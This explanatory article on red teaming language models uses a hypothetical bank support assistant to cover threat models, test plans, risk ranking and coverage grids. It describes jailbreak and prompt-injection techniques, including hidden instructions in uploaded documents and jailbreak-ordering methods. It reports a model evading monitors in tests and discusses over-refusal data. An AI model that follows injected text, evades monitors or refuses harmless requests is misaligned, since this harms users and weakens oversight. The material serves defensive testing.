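# Red teaming language models: planning adversarial prompt tests and using the results in safety work

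## What red teaming a language model means

Red teaming a language model means attacking it, with its owner's permission, to find failures that someone can then fix. A language model is a program that generates text in reply to text, so most of the attacks are also text. Products such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on language models. A tester writes a message (a prompt), steers a long conversation, or plants a document that the model will read later, then checks how the model responds. The model might produce dangerous instructions, an insult, or somebody's private phone number, or it might take an action that nobody asked for.

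Definitions of red teaming differ on whether it includes fixing the weaknesses found. The glossary entry for *artificial intelligence red-teaming* from NIST, the US standards institute, covers only the search, which it calls a "structured testing effort" to find weaknesses in an AI system, often with the developer's cooperation. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, also includes the repair. Testers probe the model for harmful outputs, and the developer then updates the model to avoid them. For safety work, the purpose of testing is the repair, because a successful attack will work again if nobody acts on the report.

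The system under attack is called the target. Whether it is a bare model or a complete application considerably affects what a tester can find.

### From training text to a running product

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the making of an AI system into six stages, beginning with the collection and filtering of data. In the next stage, pretraining, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the model over weeks or months, and the model picks up patterns from them. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but has not yet been trained to behave as an assistant. A model can later repeat text it was trained on. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) got a chatbot to recite passages of its training data and to give out real hospital phone numbers as its own. Filtering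 the data beforehand removes only some of this material.

Developers then fine-tune the base model by training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of material. Some of this material consists of example answers to imitate. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people's preferences between answers supply a reward, and training pushes the model towards answers that earn more of it. The model learns to decline certain requests during fine-tuning, but it can end up refusing too many or too few. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, wrote 250 safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, plus 200 dangerous counterparts, and tested several models on them. Mistral 7B, a small open model, answered almost all the safe questions but also complied with more unsafe ones than any other model tested. Meta's Llama 2 refused many of the safe questions. *XSTest* attributes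 such refusals to models having become oversensitive to particular words.

Before release, the developer builds a product around the model. Part of that product is the system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's input. It can change the model's behaviour a lot. In tests by Röttger and colleagues, Llama 2 fully refused 38% of safe questions with its original system prompt and 14% without one. A cautionary system prompt made Mistral 7B behave less unsafely, but also raised its full refusals of safe questions from 0.8% to 9.6%. These models and percentages are long out of date, but a tester who omits the system prompt or uses the wrong one is still testing a different product from the one being released.

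Many products also have safety classifiers, separate models that screen inputs or outputs and can block them. A classifier can let a harmful request through or stop a harmless one. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% because too many were false alarms, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology. Two products can differ only in their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. An attack that fails against Fable may therefore have been stopped by a safeguard that Mythos users would not encounter, so a red-team result is hard to interpret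 without knowing which configuration was tested. For the previous version, Anthropic also tested a "helpful-only" variant with no safeguards to see the model's underlying capabilities.

An application may also give the model tools, such as an email account, a web browser, a database, or somewhere to run code. A bad answer can then lead to a bad action, and every page or message that a tool fetches gives an attacker another way to influence the model.

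After release, developers monitor the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes monitors for GPT-6 Astra that check the model's reasoning and actions and halt anything that appears unauthorised. These monitors supplement trained refusals and classifiers. OpenAI warned users that the monitors would sometimes stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious link to cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that the model sometimes evaded the monitors in tests that pushed it to do so.

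### Jailbreaks, injections and refusals

A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation that gets a model to do what its safety training or rules forbid. As a trivial example, suppose a publisher runs a chatbot about a detective novel, with a rule against naming the murderer. The chatbot refuses when a reader asks directly, but it reveals the name when another reader asks for a bedtime story in which the detective explains the case to her cat.

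In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read on the user's behalf, and the user is usually the victim. For example, an email might include a line in white type telling any AI reader to recommend the sender's bakery. If an assistant's summary of the email then praises the bakery, the injection has worked. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, describe a more harmful version from their work at Microsoft, in which a scammer's email makes the assistant pass on a malicious link. Both attacks work because language models often struggle to distinguish instructions they should follow from text they should only process.

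A refusal is a response that declines the request, such as when a user asks for a stranger's passport number and the assistant won't provide it. Some responses are harder to classify. Röttger and colleagues counted a response as a full refusal even if the model only offered an alternative, such as decorating a piñata instead of smashing it. They used a separate category, partial refusal, when a model objected to "killing time" at an airport but then listed pleasant ways to do it.

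Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. When asked where to buy a can of coke, Llama 2 replied that the request was harmful and illegal. Over-refusal matters in red teaming because a model that refuses everything is harmless but useless. Ganguli and colleagues saw a mild form of this problem in the assistants that their testers found hardest to break, which tended to stay harmless by being evasive. A red team that counts only harmful answers will score such evasiveness as an improvement.

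### How it differs from a benchmark and a penetration test

Red teaming is an open-ended search in which the tester follows up whatever looks promising and may end up testing something nobody had planned to test. A safety benchmark, such as *XSTest*, is instead a fixed set of prompts with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Because every model is given the same prompts, a benchmark is good for comparing different models or successive versions of one model.

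A benchmark misses anything its makers had not thought of. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that benchmarks measure existing notions of harm, and a model with new abilities may do harm in new ways. Benchmarks also become less reliable once their contents leak into training data. After GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to exploit known software flaws, OpenAI worried about such a leak and built a replacement from 20 more recent flaws.

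Red teaming can prove that a failure exists, but it gives a poor idea of how common the failure is, and a search that finds nothing proves little. Perez and colleagues treat a lack of harmful responses as evidence of low risk only on the kinds of cases tested. The results also depend heavily on who is searching. In the study by Ganguli and colleagues, about 50 of the roughly 300 testers produced about 80% of the attacks, so the collection largely reflects what those 50 people thought to try.

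In practice, red teaming and benchmarking overlap. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that automated red teaming blurs the line between the two, and cites Anthropic's description of red teaming as a "qualitative approach" that can come before quantitative tests. When a team saves its successful prompts and reruns them on the next model, it is using them as a benchmark.

In a penetration test, an older practice, security specialists try to break into a computer system through faulty code, careless configuration or stolen passwords. Their findings are usually reproducible and explainable, and the severity is fairly easy to rate. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that a harmful answer from a language model often has none of these properties. The same prompt may work on one attempt and fail on the next, the reason it worked may be unclear, and reasonable people may disagree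 about how bad the answer was. A conventional penetration test will miss such an answer because the software is not malfunctioning in the ordinary sense.

Testers who only chat with the model can miss security flaws in the software around it. Microsoft's team examined an AI video-processing service and found an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a common piece of video software. An attacker could have exploited it with a specially made file to reach the service's internal resources. The remedy was to update FFmpeg and isolate it from the network; retraining the model would not have fixed the flaw. Few people are good at both safety and security testing. A beginner's guide in Indicator, by the founder of an adversarial testing team at Google, covers only safety on the grounds that security testing needs different skills and tools.

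Practitioners disagree about what counts as red teaming. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), staff at outsourcing firms described simulated attacks aimed at technical risks, while a risk manager described something closer to content moderation done in advance. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, warns regulators against using the term for all AI testing, because red teaming is a single phase of a longer process. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that the field has become too absorbed in the technical flaws of finished models and has lost the older habit of questioning a plan before anyone carries it out. That criticism seems right but incomplete. Adversarial prompts can't settle whether a hospital should have a chatbot at all, but a hospital that has already bought one still needs to know how it fails.

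### Where the practice came from

The name "red team" comes from the Cold War. According to *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024), the US military began the practice in the 1960s, in simulations meant to anticipate Soviet threats, and red stood for the Soviet side. Computer security specialists later borrowed the term for staff or contractors who imitate an intruder. Microsoft formally set up its AI red team in 2018, and at first the team looked for ordinary security holes and for inputs that would fool older machine-learning systems. Chatbots were not yet much of a concern, although Microsoft had withdrawn its bot Tay in 2016 after hostile users got it to post racist and sexual tweets.

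Two papers from 2022 shaped much of how language models are tested today. In one, Perez and colleagues at DeepMind and New York University used one language model, now called an attacker model, to attack another. The attacker model wrote half a million questions for a large chatbot, and a classifier flagged 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) as offensive. The researchers proposed using the method alongside human testers, partly because a biased or inaccurate classifier would raise false alarms and miss real failures.

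Ganguli and colleagues recruited 324 crowdworkers to try to make an AI assistant behave badly, and collected 38,961 attacks. At each turn, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. The team let the workers decide what counted as harmful. It then used their choices to train a model that scores replies for harmlessness, and used the scores to build safer assistants. Assistants trained by reinforcement learning became harder to attack as they grew larger, while the other kinds showed no such trend. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and within a year the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest public AI red-teaming exercise up to then.

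### Who does the work

Finding failures and fixing them are often separate jobs. Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and the product teams have the resources to deal with them. Breaking a system and repairing it take different skills, and somebody has to budget for both. Independence probably matters too, because an engineer who wrote a filter knows which attacks it should stop and will tend to try those. Some testers come from outside the company. Anthropic runs most of its evaluations in-house but also engages crowdworkers for adversarial testing and external evaluators, who may get versions of the model with or without its harmlessness training. A drawback of this separation is that a report can go unread. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that continually attacking and defending a system together, which security people call purple teaming, may do more than a single round of red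 teaming.

Red teaming is a repeated cycle. The people responsible for the product work with safety and policy staff to plan the tests, deciding which harms matter and which version of the system to attack. Testers search for failures, by hand or with attacker models. Judges, who may be subject experts, trained raters or another model, decide which responses count as failures. Product engineers fix what they can in the surrounding system, such as by changing a filter or removing a permission, and the training team retrains the model where its own behaviour is at fault. Testers then retest with the old attacks, some new ones and a set of harmless requests, and managers with the authority to delay a launch decide on release. Reports of problems found after launch go into the plan for the next round. OpenAI went through most of this with GPT-6 Astra in 2026. It held back parts of the model's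 development and release while it strengthened the protections, checked that jailbreaks from earlier testing no longer worked, and tested the result with its newest automated attackers. It also planned a round-the-clock team to investigate problems reported after launch.

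## Planning the tests and choosing which come first

A red team can send only a tiny fraction of the messages a model might receive, so most of its planning is about what to leave out. Suppose a bank is about to launch a support assistant. Logged-in customers chat with it about their accounts and upload documents for it to read, such as receipts and letters. It can also issue refunds without staff approval. The bank rents the underlying model from an AI company and has added its own system prompt and a safety classifier that screens the replies. The red team has a few weeks to test the assistant.

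### Microsoft's threat model

A threat model is a structured description of how something could go wrong. The one that Bullwinkel and colleagues use at Microsoft has five parts. The system is the model or application under test, and the actor is the person the testers imitate. The third part, tactics, techniques and procedures, describes what the actor does. Tactics are the broad stages of the attack, such as getting past a defence, techniques are the methods, such as a jailbreak, and procedures are the exact steps needed to reproduce the attack. The weakness is whatever makes the attack possible, and the impact is the harm that follows. Here are two of the bank's worries in this form.

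| Part | Stolen refund | Customer in distress |
|---|---|---|
| System | Assistant, document reader and refund tool | Assistant and reply classifier |
| Actor | Fraudster with an account at the bank | Customer who has lost their savings and mentions suicide |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | Prompt injection: upload a receipt containing a hidden instruction to pay, then ask about it | No attack: the customer explains the problem over several messages |
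| Weakness | The model takes text in a document for an instruction, and nobody checks the refund | Neither training nor the system prompt prepared the model for this conversation |
| Impact | The bank loses money | The customer may come to harm |

An attack can exploit several weaknesses at once, as the fraudster's does here. The bank could make the model better at ignoring hidden instructions or have a person approve large refunds, and it may well need to do both.

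Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting with impact, the last part of the threat model, and working back to the attacks that could cause it. The bank's team might begin with "the bank pays a refund it does not owe" and list the routes to that outcome. A document could contain a hidden instruction, a customer could lie about a purchase until the assistant gives in, or the refund tool could have an ordinary bug that lets it accept somebody else's account number without any special prompt. A team that started from its favourite jailbreaks would probably spend the first week on less serious failures, such as getting the assistant to swear.

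A model's likely impacts depend on where people use it as well as on what it can do. Microsoft gives the example of a model that could help with creative writing or summarise patient records, and the stakes are far higher in the second use. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) found that practitioners often neglect context when they design attacks and build datasets, and value new ways of breaking a model more than the circumstances in which someone might get hurt.

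By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products, and Bullwinkel and colleagues drew eight lessons from them. Teams should start from what the system can do and where people will use it. They rarely need mathematically optimised attacks, and they should not confuse red teaming with benchmarking. Automation helps them cover more ground, but some judgements still need people. The last three lessons are that harmful content is common but hard to measure, that language models worsen old security risks and add new ones, and that the work of securing a system is never finished.

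That is a lot of experience, but it is one company's experience with its own products, and the paper does not compare teams that started from impacts with teams that started from attacks. The case for starting from impacts rests mainly on the reasoning, which is sound. However, people can only work back from harms they have already thought of, so some of the budget has to go to exploratory testing without a particular harm in mind.

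### Three rules for choosing attacks

Once the team knows which harms it cares about, there are still far more possible attacks than it has time to try. Microsoft's lessons contain three rules for choosing among them.

Testers can skip attacks that the model is too weak to understand. Some attackers disguise a request in base64, a standard way of encoding data as plain text. A large model may decode the request and follow it, while a small one can't, so testing the small one this way probably wastes money. A small model may also know too little about weapons or hacking to be worth testing for dangerous advice on them. Greater ability can also be a reason to add tests. Microsoft's team found that the larger models in its Phi-3 family were generally better at following instructions, which makes a model more useful but may also make it easier to jailbreak.

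This rule applies only to the current model. If the bank's supplier replaces it with a more capable one, the team should put every attack it skipped for this reason back on the list. The bank may not notice the change. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (Zhou, 2026) treats instability as a separate category of risk because a supplier's update can alter a product's behaviour even when the product's code stays the same. A plan should therefore record the exact model version and the reason for skipping each attack.

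Another rule is to try simple attacks before gradient-based ones. A gradient-based attack uses the model's internal numbers to calculate which small changes to a prompt would make a forbidden answer more likely, then repeats the calculation many times. This takes a lot of computing and usually requires full access to the model, which most commercial suppliers do not give. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that basic methods often worked as well or better. One model that accepted images usually refused harmful requests typed as text but often complied when testers wrote the instructions on a picture. They also cite Apruzzese and colleagues' analysis of 100 fraudulent web pages that had slipped past a machine-learning filter. The fraudsters had used tricks such as cropping images and stretching logos.

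Simple methods can also be combined into a serious attack. In one operation, Microsoft's testers wrote all of their prompts by hand. They used prompts in a less common language to discover the names of an application's internal functions, then used a prompt injection to make the model write a script that called those functions. They ran the script to extract private user data.

Testing simple attacks first makes sense because real attackers tend to use the easiest method that works. This argument is weaker when the attacker is rich or has a lot to gain, and once somebody publishes a difficult attack, others can use it with little effort. The bank can reasonably leave gradient-based attacks until late in its plan. The company that supplies the model would be unwise to leave them out, because it has full access to the model and many more attackers to worry about.

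The remaining rule is to test how the model responds to ordinary users as well as attackers. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful reply is probably worse when the user did nothing to provoke it. Their team has held long conversations in the role of someone who is grieving, wants mental health advice or intends self-harm. Testers also looked for gender bias in an image generator by asking for pictures of people such as a secretary and a boss without stating anyone's gender. They ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the results by hand.

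An ordinary user can also lead an assistant outside its job. Zhou gives the example of a user who asks an assistant meant to explain clinical research software which treatment to choose. Even a correct answer could breach regulations. Similarly, a customer of the bank might ask its assistant whether to move their pension into shares.

### What goes into the test plan

A test plan describes these choices in enough detail that another team can repeat the work and managers can see what the plan leaves out. The bank's plan might look like this.

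| Item | Entry in the bank's plan |
|---|---|
| Harms | Wrongful refunds, leaked customer data, bad replies to people in distress, investment advice, abusive text |
| Actors and skill | Ordinary customers, a fraudster who copies attacks from a forum, a skilled attacker with a week to spare |
| Access | Chat and uploads only for most tests; system prompt and logs as well for the rest |
| Languages | The four languages the bank supports, plus two that it does not |
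| Turns | Single messages, and conversations of up to 20 messages |
| Safeguards | All on; then a repeat with the bank's own classifier off |
| Budget | 200 tester hours, 20,000 model calls, 20 hours from a mental health specialist |
| Stopping rule | Enough precision on the ranked risks, or the end of the budget |
| Permissions | Written approval from the bank, a check of the supplier's terms, test accounts with no real money |
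| Legal limits | No real customer data and no illegal material; harmless stand-ins instead |

A team can start from an existing list of harm categories and remove those that do not apply. A March 2025 guide from Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, names seven perspectives that every set of scenarios must address, though the amount of attention can vary: toxic output, misinformation and manipulation, fairness, high-risk or unintended use, privacy, security, and robustness. For example, a system that handles no personal information does not need a high standard of privacy protection. The guide also recommends inventing personas for the expected users, which makes it easier to imagine what they might type. Indicator's beginner's guide includes personas in its six steps, which are defining harms, building testing personas, creating a prompt library, exploring openly, sorting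 the successes into types of failure, and finally running an optimised attack.

How strongly a negative result suggests that a system is safe depends on how much access the testers had. In black-box testing, they know only what an outsider would. White-box testing gives them the internal design, and grey-box testing gives them part of it. The bank can only test the rented model as a black box, but it wrote the system prompt and the refund tool and can show both to its testers. Black-box tests are closer to what a real attacker experiences, but white-box tests find more problems per hour. White-box tests also account for attackers who are insiders, or outsiders who have had months to work out the design.

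The plan also has to state where the tests will run. Japan AISI warns that attacks on a live service can slow it down for customers and set off its alarms, and that a system that learns from its users may learn from the attacks. A separate copy avoids these problems but may behave differently. The bank would do most of its testing on a copy, then confirm a few important results on the live system using the testers' own accounts. The bank also needs to decide how much proof it wants. The Japanese guide distinguishes between showing that an attack is possible, giving evidence that it is likely to work, and confirming that it works. For the refund attack, an approved payment of one penny between two test accounts is enough proof.

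It is easy to forget languages other than English when planning tests. When Microsoft tested its Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well from English, the only language used in the later stages of training. But all four languages have plenty of text for a model to learn from, and the team left open whether the result would hold for languages with much less. Translating the prompts is not always enough, because what counts as harmful also varies between countries. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes an alliance that Microsoft set up that year with universities and regional experts.

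The plan should state separately whether to test single messages or long conversations. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* found that teams often leave this choice unspecified, and that the vagueness affects every later stage of the work. A customer in distress rarely explains everything in one message. If the bank tests only opening messages, it may find that the assistant responds well to "I've lost all my savings" but never learn how it responds an hour into the conversation.

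Repeating the tests with the classifier off shows how much the bank depends on it. Suppose 30 of 100 attacks succeed with the classifier off and one succeeds with it on. The product may look safe, but a way around the classifier would expose customers to the other 29.

A plan needs two kinds of stopping rule. The first decides when the team has learned enough. The simplest rule of this kind gives every test the same number of repetitions, which wastes effort on cases whose result is already clear. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, proposes repeating a test only while its estimate is still uncertain, with extra caution when the measured rate is close to zero, because rare successes matter most there. In a trial evaluation with 200 items and ten planned repetitions of each, the method removed 57% to 97% of the runs, depending on the settings, and reached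 equivalent overall conclusions.

When the aim is to find new failures, the team can plot how many scenarios have broken against the number of attack strategies tried. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) calculates such a discovery curve with a formula from medical statistics, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which was designed for patients who drop out of a study. At each step, it divides the number of scenarios that have just broken by the number still in play, subtracts the result from one, and multiplies the answers together:

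share still unbroken after s strategies = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₛ/nₛ)

Here n is the number of scenarios still under test at that step and d is the number that break. Suppose the bank has 20 scenarios and the first strategy breaks 4. The testers then run out of time for 6 of the other 16, and the second strategy breaks 2 of the remaining 10. The share still unbroken is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the estimated discovery rate is 36%. Dividing the 6 broken scenarios by all 20 would give only 30%, because that counts the abandoned scenarios as safe. The estimate assumes that the testers did not abandon the hardest scenarios. If the curve flattens, the team has probably exhausted its current strategies and should find new ones or stop.

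The second kind of stopping rule is for emergencies. Japan AISI asks teams to agree beforehand when to halt an exercise, whom to call if something breaks and how to restore the system. The team should report a critical flaw to the people responsible at once rather than wait for the final report. It also needs a way to tell its own attacks from real ones during the exercise.

Even with the bank's permission, the supplier's terms may limit the number of queries, and the Japanese guide tells teams to avoid flooding a commercial service with requests, since other customers share it. Permission also does not make illegal material legal. For tests of whether an image tool will undress people, Indicator's guide says to use synthetic pictures or pictures of objects and never to produce a fake nude of an identifiable person, which is a crime in some places. The bank can similarly use invented customers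 and account numbers. Some attacks will still be off limits. Japan AISI recommends that the final report list any high-risk scenario the team decided not to run, so that nobody assumes the system passed it.

### OWASP's manual as a comparison

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, released its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* in October 2026. Unlike Microsoft's threat model, which describes a single attack, the manual describes a whole project in eight consecutive phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation.

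NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, describes the phases in the draft released for comment in July. During reconnaissance, testers learn what they can about the target, for instance by guessing the underlying model from the way it refuses requests. They then map every point where someone could reach or influence the system and compare the map with published lists of threats to decide what to test. After the attacks, they check whether a compromise can outlast a single chat, for example by corrupting the assistant's memory. Finally, they measure what data got out and how far the damage could spread.

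The bank's team would find different things with each approach. By mapping, it would quickly find the upload button and the refund tool, and it might find a forgotten route into the system that nobody would discover by thinking about harms. The distressed customer would not appear on the map as a threat, because that customer is using the system as the bank intended. The team would easily identify that customer by starting from impacts. The manual covers safety as well as security, and its planning phase includes setting objectives, so the bank should list the possible harms there and then follow the remaining phases. It should also adopt the manual's check for persistence, which is easy to overlook when a team describes one attack at a time.

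### Ranking tests by expected harm

With a list of possible harms and routes to them, the team needs an order. A simple method is to estimate how much harm each failure would do in a month:

expected monthly harm = exposures × failure probability × harm weight

Exposures are the number of times the situation arises each month. The failure probability is the chance that the assistant responds badly in that situation. The harm weight is how bad one failure is compared with the mildest harm on the list, which has a weight of 1. The bank's figures are all invented.

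| Test | Exposures a month | Failure probability | Harm weight | Expected monthly harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad reply to a distressed customer | 1,000 | 0.02 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Refund instruction hidden in a document | 200 | 0.10 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Abusive text through a public jailbreak | 2,000 | 0.05 | 1 | 100 |

The distressed customer comes first, even though the assistant handles 98 of every 100 such conversations well. The jailbreak is the most common of the three situations, but it comes last by a wide margin because the person who sees the abusive text has gone to some trouble to get it. Without the calculation, many teams would probably have started with the hidden instruction, because it looks most like hacking.

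The harm weights are value judgements. A weight of 50 for a stolen refund and 100 for a bad reply to someone in distress implies that two thefts are as bad as one such reply, and a different bank might reasonably equate ten thefts, or a thousand, with one such reply. The bank bears the loss from a theft but the customer bears the harm from a bad reply, so whoever is responsible for the bank's losses should not set the weights alone. The team should agree on them before testing begins, when nobody yet knows which choice would make the results look better. The judges separately score the severity of each actual response.

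### Where the ranking can mislead

The failure probabilities are guesses, since the purpose of the tests is to find them out. Records of past incidents are only a limited guide. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that security practitioners again put prompt injection at the top of OWASP's 2026 list of risks to language model applications, though it would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to stop injections, so few clean cases reach a public database. That is plausible, but the gap could also arise because practitioners overestimate a famous threat. Either way, a bank with weak defences could suffer far more incidents than the public record suggests.

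The formula at least shows which probability estimates matter most. Multiplying exposures by harm weight shows how sensitive expected harm is to the probability. For the distressed customer, that product is 100,000, so each percentage point of error changes expected harm by 1,000 units. The same error changes it by 100 units for the hidden instruction and 20 for the jailbreak. Even if the jailbreak worked every time, its expected harm would be only 2,000. A more precise estimate for the jailbreak would therefore be nearly useless, while the other two need a quick pilot test before the team commits the rest of its budget.

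The pilot has to be large enough to give a useful estimate of each failure rate. If the assistant fails 2% of distressed customers, 50 test conversations have a 36% chance of showing no failures, and 150 have about a 5% chance. For the hidden instruction, 5 successes in 50 attempts would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 22%, or an expected harm of roughly 300 to 2,200. The top of that range is above the original estimate for the distressed customer. A pilot can also mislead if the test cases are unrealistic, because it measures how often the testers' documents work, and a fraudster may write better ones.

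Exposures can change too, and a deliberate attack can become more frequent because it succeeds. A fraudster who gets one refund will come back and may tell friends, whereas treating distressed customers badly does not increase their number. If the 200 malicious documents a month became 1,000, the expected harm would rise from 1,000 to 5,000 and the order would reverse. It is therefore wise to repeat the calculation for deliberate attacks, using the exposures expected if the method became public.

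The formula is least reliable for catastrophes. Suppose the bank's team worries that an attacker could use the assistant to copy every customer's records. The team assumes one serious attempt a month, a 1 in 100,000 chance of success and a harm weight of 10 million. The expected harm is then 100, the same as for the abusive text. If the chance is really 1 in 1,000, the expected harm is 10,000 and this becomes the most important test on the list. Nobody can tell those two probabilities apart by intuition, and the team would need around 300,000 attempts without a success to support the lower one.

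Such harms should therefore get a minimum amount of testing whatever their rank. For the bank, this could mean several days of work by a skilled attacker with full knowledge of the system, plus an inspection of what the assistant can do. If its database login can only read the record of the customer in the conversation, no prompt can make the assistant fetch other customers' records through that login. Checking this takes an afternoon and is more useful than testing thousands of sampled prompts. A model developer would set a separate minimum for each such harm, such as help with weapons or serious cyberattacks, since a model may be well protected against one and poorly against another.

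Finally, the ranking is based only on harm, not on how much effort a test takes or whether anyone could act on the result. If the second-ranked harm takes a day to test and the first takes a month, it may be better to test the second one first. If the bank has already decided to have staff approve every refund, it can postpone most of the refund tests until it has built the approval step.

### Coverage, known failures and exploration

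A ranked list tends to concentrate effort on a few familiar combinations of harm and attack, and a coverage grid shows which combinations haven't been tested. Each cell combines a harm, a technique and a level of access. The bank's grid has four harms, four techniques and three levels of access: a customer, an outsider who can only get a document in front of the assistant, and an employee who can edit the system prompt. Some of the 48 cells are impossible, because an outsider who only supplies a document can't use techniques that need a conversation. Halfway through the project, part of the grid for customers might look like this:

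| Harm | Plain request | Long conversation | Disguised text | Hidden instruction in a document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refund | 0 of 100 failed | 2 of 40 | untested | 7 of 60 |
| Bad reply in distress | 2 of 150 | 4 of 80 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Leaked customer data | 0 of 50 | untested | 0 of 30 | untested |
| Abusive text | 0 of 50 | 1 of 20 | 3 of 50 | 0 of 20 |

The most worrying cell is the untested one at the end of the leaked-data row, for hidden instructions. These have already produced wrongful refunds and may well extract data too, so the team should test this cell next. Without the grid, someone could see that none of the 80 attempts to obtain customer data succeeded and conclude that the data is safe.

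Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, built a grid for the whole field from 932 research papers. Its four rows are the attacker's goals (harmful output, control of the system or its tools, private information, or disruption of the service), and its six columns are techniques. The three main benchmarks they examined covered at most 6 of the 24 cells. HarmBench, which tests for harmful output, shared no cells with the two benchmarks for agents. None of the three tested for disruption of the service, so a team that passes them all has learned nothing about that risk. Published attacks of that kind can make a model generate 46 times as much text as normal, at the owner's expense.

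The 25% figure depends on treating all cells as equal. When Iyer and colleagues weighted each cell by the number of attack types known to fall in it, coverage rose to about 80%, because the benchmarks concentrate on the attacks that researchers have studied most. Neither number measures danger. A cell may be rare in the literature because it is unimportant or because nobody has looked, and the grid doesn't show which. For a single product, the team should mark the cells that matter to it and count only those. It should also count techniques rather than names, because one gradient-based attack appeared under 29 different names in the papers.

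A report should give the coverage of attack techniques, which the team set in the plan, alongside the attack success rate. This rate is the share of attacks that a judge counts as successful, averaged over the techniques the team included. *AutoPI* (2026) points out that it cannot show a weakness to a technique the team left out. The study compared three defences against prompt injection. PI-Guard lowered the success rate most but removed only 12.5% of the distinct vulnerabilities, and MELON removed 18.8%. None of the three reduced the number of injection methods that worked.

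The last decision is how to divide the effort between known attacks and the search for new ones. Known attacks are a good place to start. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) took a library of 30 known jailbreaks and allowed five attempts at each harmful request. Against GPT-5.2, trying the jailbreaks in order of their past success succeeded on 77% of the requests, compared with 19% for a random order. With the safety classifier Llama Guard in front of the same model, however, the order based on past success succeeded on only 19%. The jailbreak with the best record fell out of the top ten, and the one that had been seventh became the best.

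One of the remedies in the study is Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing between options while still learning about them. The program treats each jailbreak's past success rate as the result of five imaginary trials, then adds one success and one failure so that no jailbreak starts at 0% or 100%. A jailbreak with a past success rate of 80% therefore starts with five successes and two failures, an average of 71%. Five real failures bring that down to 42%. Before each new request, the program draws a random number for each jailbreak from the range of success rates that its record supports, then tries the jailbreaks in order, starting with the highest number. Jailbreaks with little data have a wide range, so their numbers are sometimes high enough for them to be tried.

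With Llama Guard in place, Thompson sampling raised the success rate within five attempts from 19% to 25.4%. Combining feedback with a language model's judgement about which jailbreak suited which request raised it to 34.6%. Without a classifier, feedback made almost no difference, because the historical order was still good. The bank should therefore distrust old rankings after any change to the safeguards and run a small pilot before relying on them. All of these methods only reorder the same 30 jailbreaks and cannot discover new ones.

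That has to come from people or attacker models with time to explore. The right share of time for exploration depends on how much the team already knows. Before its first launch, the bank has no past failures to retest, so it might give 80 of its 200 tester hours to the ranked harms, 30 to pilots, 30 to the minimum for catastrophes and 60 to open exploration, starting from the empty cells of the grid. By the third release, a machine can rerun the old failures overnight, and most of the human hours can go to exploration. Exploration is the easiest item to cut when the schedule slips, because nobody can name the failures it would have found, so the team should protect those hours in the plan.

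## How people and attacker models search for failures

Once a team has agreed on its test plan, people or attacker models can write the prompts. A person can follow a hunch and notice a reply that is wrong in an unexpected way, but may only get through a few dozen conversations in a day. An attacker model can try thousands of prompts overnight, but they tend to be repetitive. The bank from the planning example can afford to use both to test its support assistant.

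### A human test session

A session starts with a brief. For the customer in distress, the bank's brief might give a persona (a 58-year-old who has lost his savings to a fake investment site), the kind of failure to look for, and a limit of 20 messages. It should also list the subjects testers may decline. Before starting, the tester writes a line about the approach, such as "mention the loss in passing, then sound more hopeless". Ganguli and colleagues asked their testers for a similar line to keep each attack on a single topic. The line also helps later readers understand what the tester was trying to do.

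The tester then adjusts each message to the reply before it. Suppose that at the fourteenth message the customer writes that he no longer sees the point of anything, and the assistant offers him a loan. The tester changes one detail at a time to find the cause. If the offer disappears when the customer leaves out the word "debt", that word may be the trigger. Replies vary between attempts, so the tester replays the conversation five times and gets the loan offer three times.

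The log entry should let an engineer who was not there reproduce the failure. It should include every message and reply in full, any actions the assistant took, the versions of the model, system prompt and classifier, the tester's plan, the number of replays, and a first opinion on how serious the failure is. Testers should also log unsuccessful attempts, because nobody can calculate a failure rate or fill in the coverage grid without them.

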